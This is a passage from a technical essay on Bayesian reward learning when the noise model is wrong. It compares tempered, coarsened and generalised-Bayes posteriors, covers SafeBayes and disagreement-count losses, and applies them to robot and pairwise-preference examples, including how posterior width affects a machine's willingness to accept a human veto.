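Lowering β changes the predicted rate at which the owner takes the path at each possible cost, so the cost that matches the observed 73.1% moves from 3 minutes to the correct 6. Tempering leaves those predictions unchanged and only gives each choice less weight. η would have to fall to about 0.012 before the 95% interval reached 6, as if the robot had watched five choices instead of 400, and the best-fitting cost would still be 3.

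Tempering suits the lawn robot when the posterior's centre is already correct. When half the detours took 4 minutes and half took 8, the errors from the wrong β cancelled, but the posterior was too narrow. Tempering with a power of about 0.45 would correct its width.

The difference between η and β is easy to miss in linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is fixed, doubling it has the same effect on the coefficients as halving η, because the variance only sets how much each squared error counts. In a Boltzmann model, β also appears in the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and that sum depends on the rewards.

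### Fifty perfect observations that spoil a fit

When a model has many unknowns and little data, tempering can improve the estimates as well as widen the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) give an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* in which the improvement is large.

In the simplest version, a computer tosses a fair coin for each observation. If it lands heads, the computer draws an input at random between −1 and 1, and the output is normal noise around zero. If it lands tails, the input and the output are both exactly zero. The analyst fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

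The correct curve is a flat line at zero, which the model includes, and the easy points lie exactly on it. The model's only false assumption is that the noise is constant. Yet after 100 observations, the ordinary posterior's average curve has large wiggles. The 50 or so easy points spoil the fit even though they are the most accurate data, and ordinary Bayes does very well if the analyst deletes them.

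The main experiment has 50 candidate variables, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only the first four affect the output, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Again, about half the observations are easy points, with every variable and the output equal to zero. The others have a noise variance of 1/20. The KL-closest parameters are the true coefficients with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and zero. Unlike in the three-answer example, these are the parameters the analyst wants.

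Averaged over 30 runs, the squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times that of the best parameters until there were about 100 observations. It favoured models with too many variables and underestimated its errors. It recovered in larger samples, but needed more observations with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, it performed very well with either number of variables.

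Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that ordinary Bayes would never recover if the number of variables were unlimited, but they acknowledge that simulations can't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that such a failure can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

### A mixture that predicts better than any of its members

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its candidate models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and this average can behave unlike any of them.

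Suppose a robot considers two rewards, one predicting that its owner picks tea 20% of the time and the other 80%. If the owner picks tea half the time, both are wrong, but an equal mixture of their predictions is right. A model is convex if every mixture of its members' predictions is also the prediction of some member. The robot's model is not convex, and neither is the regression model, since a mixture of two normal curves can have two humps and a single normal curve has only one.

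In the regression, a model with many variables can use its spare coefficients to pass close to the noisy points, so it can have a low noise level, which gives the easy points a very high likelihood. Halving the assumed standard deviation adds 0.69 nats at each easy point, or about 35 nats over 50 of them. The complicated models make different predictions away from zero, so their mixture is wide there and narrow at zero. The real data have the same pattern, which no single model in the mixture can reproduce.

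The mixture can therefore be closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single member, even though it consists mostly of much worse members. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the mixture can encode the data in fewer bits than the best member can. In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 observations would have had a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the model and prior had been right.

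A theorem that goes back to Andrew Barron guarantees that Bayesian predictions do almost as well in average log-likelihood as the best member of the model, even when the model is wrong. The posterior can achieve this by concentrating on the best member or by mixing bad ones. Mixing bad ones gives poor estimates of the curve, because squared error doesn't depend on how confident the predictions are at the easy points.

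The set of Bradley–Terry models is not convex either, which is why pooling the votes of different groups can produce loops. But the three-answer example has only two unknown scores, and after thousands of comparisons the posterior does little mixing of very different scores. A choice also has a probability of at most 1, so an easy comparison can't raise the likelihood without limit, as an easy point can in the regression. The regression is therefore more relevant to reward models with many features and few comparisons than to the three-answer example.

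### Choosing η by predicting the next observation

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012:

1. List some values of η. They used 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Score each parameter in that posterior by its negative log-likelihood for the next observation, average the scores over the posterior, and add the result to a running total.
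4. Pick the η with the lowest total.

The third step averages the scores of the separate parameters instead of scoring their average prediction. For the robot with two candidate rewards, an equal mixture predicts tea half the time and scores 0.693 nats whichever drink the owner picks, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.916. Averaging the separate scores avoids favoring hypercompression, which scoring the mixture would do. The usual Bayesian ways of fitting a setting like η score the mixture, and Grünwald and van Ommen got very poor results when they used one of them to choose η.

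SafeBayes chose powers well below one. It did far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right. A second version scores the posterior's average parameters instead. It usually had a lower squared error, but it overestimated the size of its errors, while the first version's error estimates were more accurate.

A small η helps if it satisfies this condition for every candidate θ, where θ* is the KL-closest one:

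average over real data of [P(data given θ) / P(data given θ*)]^η ≤ 1

The tempered posterior is then identical to the ordinary posterior of a different model that contains the true distribution, so the usual convergence theorems apply. However, learning takes about 1/η times as long.

Near the best parameters, we can check the condition using D and V, the curvature and gradient variance that give the sandwich covariance. The condition there requires η to be at most 0.5 for the coefficients of the variables and at most 0.4 for the noise variance. In the polynomial example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. Candidates with an extremely low noise level violate the condition at any positive η, because half the data lie exactly at zero. Grünwald and van Ommen note that a modified argument still works in such cases.

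The theory behind SafeBayes has gaps. In *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the main proof requires bounded likelihood ratios and covers only an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far. The chosen η also depends on the order of the data, even when that order carries no information.

The data in these experiments are contrived, but the problem persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise instead of lying exactly at zero. Rianne de Heide also found that SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London, where the noise seems to vary.

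### Was the prior to blame?

Bochkina argues that the prior could explain the failure. One of the prior's settings, b, acts like a sum of squared errors seen before any data are collected. If b is 40, it amounts to 0.4 for each of 100 observations, which is 16 times the noise variance of 0.025 that Bochkina uses. The prior would then push the estimated noise variance far too high. Bochkina also calculates that the prior halves the coefficients, and suggests using weaker priors.

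The 2017 article prints b = 40, but this looks like a misprint. Its supplement and a longer report, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), both give 1/40 and state that the value was chosen to match the true noise variance. With b = 1/40, the contribution per observation is 0.00025, or 1% of the noise variance.

A scaling error halves the coefficients by giving 100 rows of data only as much weight as one. In the actual experiment, the prior shrinks them by about 2%. In Bochkina's version of the data, the noise level is also unrelated to the variables, so there are no easy points.

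The experiments give further reasons to doubt that the prior was the cause. With the same prior and constant noise, ordinary Bayes performed excellently. In the 2014 report, Grünwald and van Ommen made the prior variance of the coefficients 1,000 times larger, and ordinary Bayes still did badly between about 90 and 130 observations, and its error spiked at some points before that. A prior that follows the advice of Adrian Raftery and colleagues worked well when half the points were easy but failed when the share was higher.

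Another of Bochkina's conditions offers a more convincing explanation. It requires the number of variables to be small compared with the number of observations, and 50 variables with 100 observations do not meet it. This fits the finding that ordinary Bayes recovers as the sample grows.

### Tempering the earlier examples

For the file that contains every label ten times, η = 0.1 corrects the posterior exactly because it cancels the tenth power. The 95% interval for the difference in reward widens from 0.85–1.13 back to 0.55–1.44. If each annotator instead gives ten separate answers with a correlation of 0.2, the right power is 1/2.8, or about 0.36.

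A single power works less well when the fault affects only part of the data. If the export script copied the labels for only some pairs, η = 0.1 would correct the intervals for those pairs but make the intervals for the others about three times too wide.

For the three unevenly judged answers, where the posterior has the wrong centre, a fixed η only postpones the false certainty. To prevent it, η has to fall as the data grows, which is what happens in the coarsened posterior of Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson. As Jewson describes it, this posterior conditions on data in the neighbourhood of what the analyst saw instead of on the exact data. When KL divergence measures the closeness, it is roughly a tempered posterior with

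η = α / (α + n),

where the engineer chooses α according to how far wrong the model might be. The n choices then count as αn/(α + n), which never exceeds α.

With the normal approximation used earlier, the posterior probability that A is better than B, which is true, is:

| Comparisons | Ordinary posterior | η = 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
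| 20,000 | 2 in a billion | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 200,000 | practically 0 | 2 in a billion | 0.18 |

None of these posteriors ever favours A. With the cap, the odds stay at almost 5 to 1 in favour of B however many people vote, and a system that picks the answer with the higher estimated reward still shows B.

The cap does matter for a machine that can ask before acting, as in the off-switch game. If a machine is about to show B instead of A and can let a well-informed person veto the change, the veto is worth less than a hundred-billionth of a unit of reward under the ordinary posterior after 20,000 comparisons. With the cap, its value stays at about 0.013, so the capped machine keeps asking indefinitely if asking reduces reward by less than that.

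However, the cap also applies when the noise model is right. If A really leads by 0.1 on the fitted scale, a machine with α = 500 will typically assign a probability of at most about 78% to A being better, even after a million comparisons. The engineer has to choose α without knowing whether the noise model is right.

### Matching η to the real uncertainty

Several methods try to set η from the data. Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker choose η by matching the expected information from an experiment. Simon Lyddon, Holmes and Walker repeatedly give the observations random weights, refit the model and choose η to match the spread of the results. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin adjust η until the posterior's intervals cover their target at the stated rate in resampled data. In a comparison by Pei-Shien Wu and Martin, Syring and Martin's method tended to give the best coverage, but in some examples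 the model was too wrong for any method to work.

In all of these methods, η can change only the width. Bochkina gives one formula of this kind, in which the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

η = trace(DV⁻¹D) / trace(D)

For the tenfold labels, this gives 0.1 if the engineer sums each annotator's gradients before computing V. If the engineer treats the rows as separate people, it gives 1, which corrects nothing. The resampling methods also work only if the engineer resamples annotators instead of rows.

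For the three answers, where the width was already about right, the formula gives η = 1.02, which would leave the posterior almost unchanged. No single η can correct all three differences in reward, because the difference between A and B needs 0.99, the one between A and C needs 0.89, and the one between B and C needs 1.18.

SafeBayes would not help with the three answers either. With a flat prior and plenty of data, changing η does not move the posterior's centre, so a lower η only spreads the posterior over scores that predict worse. After i comparisons, this spread adds about 1/(ηi) nats to the average log loss on the next one. SafeBayes would therefore choose η = 1, the highest value on its list.

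The best power can also be above one. It is 10 for Kleijn and van der Vaart's normal model when the data have a tenth of the variance the model assumes.

### What happens when the data choose η

Ray and colleagues simulated a regression in which the output depends on three independent variables, then left one out of the model. The omission doesn't bias the other two coefficients, but it doubles the unexplained variance, from the assumed 1 to 2. Tempering with a power of 0.5 would therefore give the posterior the right width.

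They compared five ways of choosing η in samples of n = 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. The η chosen by SafeBayes and by ordinary cross-validation on squared error approached a constant. Bayesian cross-validation, which maximises the probability that the averaged predictions give to left-out data, chose an η that shrank roughly like 1/n, probably because a wide posterior spreads out the predictions and so makes up for the missing noise. The posterior then stays wide however much data there is, even though the coefficients are easy to estimate.

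In other cases, Bayesian cross-validation and a simple split into training and test data can instead choose an infinite η in a fixed share of datasets. The posterior is then a single point at the maximum likelihood estimate, with no uncertainty.

Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior still approaches a normal curve around the maximum likelihood estimate if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but that this generally fails if η shrinks like 1/n. The posterior mean has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate only under a stricter condition, that η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The coarsened posterior's power shrinks like 1/n, so its prior keeps some influence however much data there is.

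Predictions are a poor guide to choosing η in large samples because they hardly depend on it. Yann McLatchie and colleagues found this for moderate and large samples in general, and the three answers show it here. After 20,000 comparisons, the ordinary posterior predicts that 46.94% of judges will prefer A to B, while the true figure is 59.9%. Setting η to 0.1 changes the prediction by about 0.003 percentage points, and the cap changes it by about 0.014. But the probability that A is better rises from 2 in a billion to 0.03 with η at 0.1 and to 0.18 with the cap, so posteriors that make nearly identical predictions can differ greatly in their certainty about which option is better.

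This doesn't contradict the regression results of Grünwald and van Ommen, where tempering greatly improved predictions. Their regressions had about as many noisy observations as variables, and the prior still strongly influenced the estimates. With two unknown scores and 20,000 comparisons, the prior has almost no influence.

Few published papers on reward learning seem to use tempered posteriors. One reason may be that engineers usually train a reward model by maximum likelihood, and raising the likelihood to a power does not move its maximum. Tempering matters more for systems that use the posterior's width to decide when to ask a question or accept a veto. The drone that forecasts where pedestrians will walk also discounts observations, but only as they get older, whereas tempering discounts them all equally.

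## Scoring rewards by disagreements instead of likelihood

Tempering changes how quickly a posterior concentrates but not where, because the log-likelihood still determines which reward fits best. A generalised-Bayes posterior replaces the log-likelihood with a loss that the engineer chooses:

posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × exp(−η × total loss of R on the observed choices)

The loss can be any measure of how badly a reward fits a choice. If it is the negative log-likelihood, the result is a tempered posterior.

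### Where the formula comes from

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the formula from an optimisation problem. Out of all probability distributions ν over rewards, the machine picks the one that minimises

η × (total loss, averaged over ν) + KL(ν ‖ prior).

The first term favours rewards that fit the choices, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Suppose two rewards start with equal probability, η is 1, and their total losses are 3 and 5. Keeping the probabilities equal gives a sum of 4. Moving all the probability to the first reward gives 3 + ln 2, about 3.69. The formula gives the first reward odds of e² to 1, about 7.4 to 1, and the lowest possible sum, 3.57. The formula always minimises the sum because the sum equals the KL divergence from ν to the formula's distribution, plus a constant.

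Bissiri and colleagues prove that the penalty must be a KL divergence if updating is to be coherent, meaning that the machine reaches the same posterior whether it updates on the choices one at a time or all together. Suppose the penalty were instead the sum of (ν − prior)²/prior. Two rewards start at 50% each, and each of two choices gives the first reward a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0. Updating on one choice at a time leaves the first reward with 25.8%, but updating on both at once leaves it with 25%. With the KL penalty, it gets 11.9% either way.

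The argument that located the ordinary posterior's limit works for any loss with a finite average. As independent choices accumulate,

log posterior odds of R1 over R2 / n → η × (expected loss of R2 − expected loss of R1).

The posterior therefore concentrates on the reward with the smallest expected loss. For the log-likelihood, this is the KL-closest reward, but another loss can lead to a different reward.

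### Counting disagreements

*Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (Jiang and Tanner, 2008) uses the number of classification errors as the loss. In its motivating example, an input is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%. The correct label is 1 for the two outer inputs and 0 for the middle one. A logistic model can't represent this pattern, and its best fit by likelihood gives label 1 a probability of 25% everywhere, so it always predicts 0 and is wrong 25% of the time. The same family of models includes a rule that predicts 1 only for the input 1, which is wrong only 12.5% of the time. A posterior based on the error count finds such a rule, while a posterior based on the likelihood concentrates on the model that always predicts 0.

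For pairwise comparisons, the equivalent loss is 1 if the person picks the option with the lower reward and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the three answers then matters. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the expected disagreements are:

| Order, best first | Disagree on A–B | Disagree on A–C | Disagree on B–C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 11.9% | 0.307 |
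| B, A, C | 59.9% | 40.1% | 11.9% | 0.373 |
| B, C, A | 59.9% | 59.9% | 11.9% | 0.439 |
| A, C, B | 40.1% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 0.561 |
| C, A, B | 40.1% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 0.627 |
| C, B, A | 59.9% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 0.693 |

This posterior concentrates on the true order, whereas the Bradley–Terry posterior put B first. The one-sided votes between B and C no longer raise B relative to A, because they add the same amount to the loss of both leading orders. With 500 comparisons, B ranks above A in only about one dataset in 200.

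How often judges compare each pair also matters much less. The true order has the fewest expected disagreements on each pair separately, so it has the lowest expected loss for any mix that includes all three pairs. If judges compare A and B only with C, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C have the same expected loss. Their posterior odds then stay at the prior odds, while a Bradley–Terry model becomes certain that B is better. The drawback is that scoring by disagreements can't use the comparisons with C to rank A and B, even when a correct Bradley–Terry model could.

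### The lawn without an assumed β

For the lawn robot, every cost above 2 minutes predicts that the owner will take the 2-minute detour. The owner takes it 73.1% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.269 for every cost above 2 and 0.731 for every cost below 2. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 10 minutes, the posterior after 400 choices is almost uniform between 2 and 10. Its 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 9.8 minutes and includes the true cost of 6. The robot that assumed β = 1 had an interval from 2.8 to 3.2 minutes.

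The wide posterior makes the robot willing to ask. Faced with a 4-minute detour, it would take the path, but it gives crossing a 25% chance of being better. A perfectly informed answer is worth 15 seconds to it on average, so it would ask if asking took one second of its owner's time.

The average estimate is also 6 minutes, but only because the prior stops at 10. With a prior that runs to 20, the average would be 11, and the robot would take a 10-minute detour to avoid the lawn. Better estimates require detours of other lengths. If half take 4 minutes and half take 8, the posterior narrows to the range between 4 and 8. Detours spread over all lengths would narrow it to 6, without the robot needing to know β.

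The posterior would narrow slowly, however. Two candidate costs that differ by δ make different predictions only for detours between them. If detours are spread evenly, about nδ of the n choices fall there, up to a constant. Near the true cost the owner is almost indifferent, so the majority for the better option is also proportional to δ. The evidence therefore grows like nδ², while chance variation in the choices grows like √(nδ). These are equal when δ is of order n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many choices, compared with four times as many under a correct likelihood.

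### The costs of counting

One drawback is that counting disagreements can't recover the sizes of the rewards. Jiang and Tanner note that multiplying all the weights in a decision rule by a positive number changes none of its decisions, so they fix one weight at 1 or −1. For the three answers, the loss doesn't depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. If each reward has an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1, the posterior averages approach 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 whether the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, so the gaps between these averages come entirely from the prior.

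Jiang and Tanner warn that averaging several good decision rules can produce a poor one, because the error count is not convex. A machine that acts on its average reward faces the same risk.

Jewson points out that a loss function does not have the fixed scale of a log-likelihood, so the engineer also has to calibrate η. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that without this calibration the posterior loses its probabilistic meaning. One method from Bissiri and colleagues sets η so that the data loss and the prior's contribution have the same expected size. With a flat prior over the six orders, this gives η = 0, which ignores the data, and they advise against using the method with flat priors. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, choose η with held-out data because it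 is not justified to give η a prior and estimate it from the same choices as the other parameters.

In the three-answer case, no single η is right for every pair. Each disagreement divides an order's weight by e^η, as if people made errors at a fixed rate of 1/(1 + e^η). The average disagreement of 30.7% corresponds to η = 0.81, but judges comparing A and B err 40.1% of the time, which corresponds to η = 0.4. If 12 of 20 judges prefer A to B, a machine with η = 0.81 favours A by 26 to 1, while the correct error rate justifies only 5 to 1. The machine's order is right, but its confidence grows too quickly. Repeated labels cause the same problem as before.

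Counting disagreements also makes computation harder. A small change in the scores usually leaves the count unchanged, so an optimiser has no slope to follow, and ten answers already have 3.6 million possible orders to search. Jiang and Tanner replace the jump between right and wrong with a steep normal curve, which turns the problem into a mixture model that standard sampling methods can handle. They prove that their method comes close to the best rule that relies on few variables, even with far more variables than observations. They also show that without variable selection its error can be close to 50%, because the data do not constrain most of the weights.

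The most serious problem arises when most people choose wrongly on a pair. Suppose A is the best answer but has an unfamiliar format, so only 45% of judges prefer it to B. Against C, A wins 90% of the time and B wins 60%. The order B, A, C has an average loss of 0.317, compared with 0.350 for the true order A, B, C, so the disagreement posterior concentrates on the wrong order. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would put A first, because A has more total wins. Counting disagreements is therefore not always safer than using the likelihood, because it replaces the likelihood's assumption about people with the assumption that the majority is right on each pair.

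### Losses built from other divergences

An engineer can instead keep the noise model and change the measure of misfit. As Jewson explains, the negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the predicted probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few surprising observations can dominate the fit. Losses based on other divergences reduce the influence of these observations. Their estimates still converge to the right parameter when the model is correct, though less efficiently, but can converge to a different parameter than maximum likelihood does when the model is wrong.

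One family is the β-divergence, whose β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. From the formula that Lee and colleagues give, setting this β to 2 gives a loss per choice of

−P(option chosen) + ½ × (sum of the squared probabilities of all the options).

The average loss is smallest when the squared differences between real and predicted choice probabilities are smallest. In the example of the kitchen robot whose owner picked tea 73 times out of 100, ordinary Bayes with a rationality coefficient of 3 favoured equal values for tea and coffee by 15 million to 1. With this loss and η = 1, the robot favours a higher value for tea by 1.4 to 1, because the 27 choices of coffee count less.

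The three answers show how much the limit depends on the divergence. Total variation, another option in Jewson's review, uses the absolute difference between the real and predicted probabilities. With C's score at 0 and equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry scores are:

| Measure of misfit | Score of A | Score of B | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.984 | 1.107 | B |
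| Squared difference | 1.024 | 1.055 | B |
| Total variation | 2.400 | 2.000 | A |

Total variation fits two pairs exactly and drops the third. Here it drops A against C, which happens to leave A ranked first, but it isn't guaranteed to drop the right pair in general.

Changing the divergence would not help the lawn robot. Its model predicts the owner's choices exactly with a penalty of 3 minutes and β = 1, so every divergence is zero at those values. A different divergence can help only when the wrong model also fits the choices badly.

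### Reward models trained on similar losses

Recent work on reward learning uses smooth versions of the disagreement count. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study losses for which the penalties for a preference and its reverse add up to a constant, such as σ(−z), where z is the chosen option's score minus the rejected one's. They prove that minimising the expected loss preserves the true ranking if the majority prefers the better option in every pair and the data cover all pairs. Their examples of noise include annotators who favour GPT-4's replies over GPT-3's regardless of quality. If that bias is strong enough to reverse a majority, the guarantee no longer applies.

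The proof allows scores to take any value, but limiting their range can change the result for the three answers. If their scores can differ by at most 2, the loss σ(−z) gives A and B the same score. Raising B's score further above C's reduces this smooth loss, and in such a small range that reduction outweighs the benefit of placing B below A. A comes first only if the range exceeds about 2.6. An engineer who limits the size of the rewards may therefore lose the protection that counting disagreements would have given.

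Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a loss of the same shape, called Soft-TAC. It approximates the proportion of preferences that a reward agrees with minus the proportion it disagrees with. In the limit where the smoothing vanishes, they prove that label noise does not change the best reward if fewer than half the labels for each pair are wrong. They compared Soft-TAC with the usual Bradley–Terry loss by training reward models, then training agents on those rewards:

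| Task and measure | Preferences | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, success rate | 148 from one person | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Reacher, final return | about 9,900 per annotator | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, final return | about 5,700 per annotator | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 1,429 | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 0.003 |

Only the result from Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator, is clearly significant, and its labels came from lap times instead of human judgements. Muslimani and colleagues learned one weight, for progress along the track, and kept the rest of the reward fixed. The Bradley–Terry loss set this weight to 0.5 and Soft-TAC set it to 7.0. As with the lawn robot, the whole error fell on this weight because it was the only unknown. They found that preferences the model got wrong produced large gradients under the Bradley–Terry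 loss, and these cancelled the gradients from the other preferences.

Both teams compute a single best reward rather than a posterior. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) computes a full posterior over the weights of several reward dimensions, but uses a Bradley–Terry likelihood instead of a disagreement loss. Although it also infers the noise level, its posterior still concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected log loss, which are the true ones if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. An engineer could combine the two approaches by putting a disagreement loss into the generalised-Bayes formula, but would then have to choose η.

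### Belief or decision rule

The main objection to a generalised-Bayes posterior is that the weight it gives a reward need not be the probability that the reward is true. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which follows from a probability model of the data, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for spreading weight over the candidates. The paper proves that the generalised-Bayes formula gives a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the data.

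Their test is to add up exp(−η × loss) over all possible observations and check that the total is the same for every candidate. The squared-difference loss fails because, with η = 1, the total is 2.57 for a reward that predicts a 50–50 choice and 2.37 for one that predicts 90–10. The disagreement count passes when no two options tie, because each comparison then has one outcome that agrees with the order and one that disagrees, so the total is always 1 + e^(−η). The count is therefore equivalent to a likelihood in which people make mistakes equally often on every pair. Jiang and Tanner's formulas contain the same likelihood.

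The objection matters in practice for losses that fail the test. McAlinn and Takanashi show that a decision maker who only minimised expected loss would put all the weight on the best candidate. The weight spreads out only because of the KL penalty, so the spread depends on a chosen η and need not measure ignorance. A robot that used these weights to calculate the value of a human veto would be treating a setting of its own algorithm as evidence about its owner.

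Bissiri and colleagues reply that ordinary Bayes is no better justified once its model is wrong. They quote the statistician Michael Goldstein, who saw "no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". In their framework, the prior and posterior describe beliefs about which parameter minimises the expected loss, so none of the candidate parameters has to have generated the data.

The reply treats the two methods equally, but it doesn't make either result the probability that a reward is true. After 20,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry posterior gives A a 2-in-a-billion chance of being better than B, which is a sensible belief only for someone certain of the Bradley–Terry model. The disagreement posterior makes A almost certain to be better, which is a sensible belief only for someone certain that judges err equally often on every pair, and that assumption is also false. But unequal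 error rates don't change the disagreement posterior's ordering as long as the majority is right on each pair, and an engineer can check this by asking a few careful judges to examine the pairs in detail.
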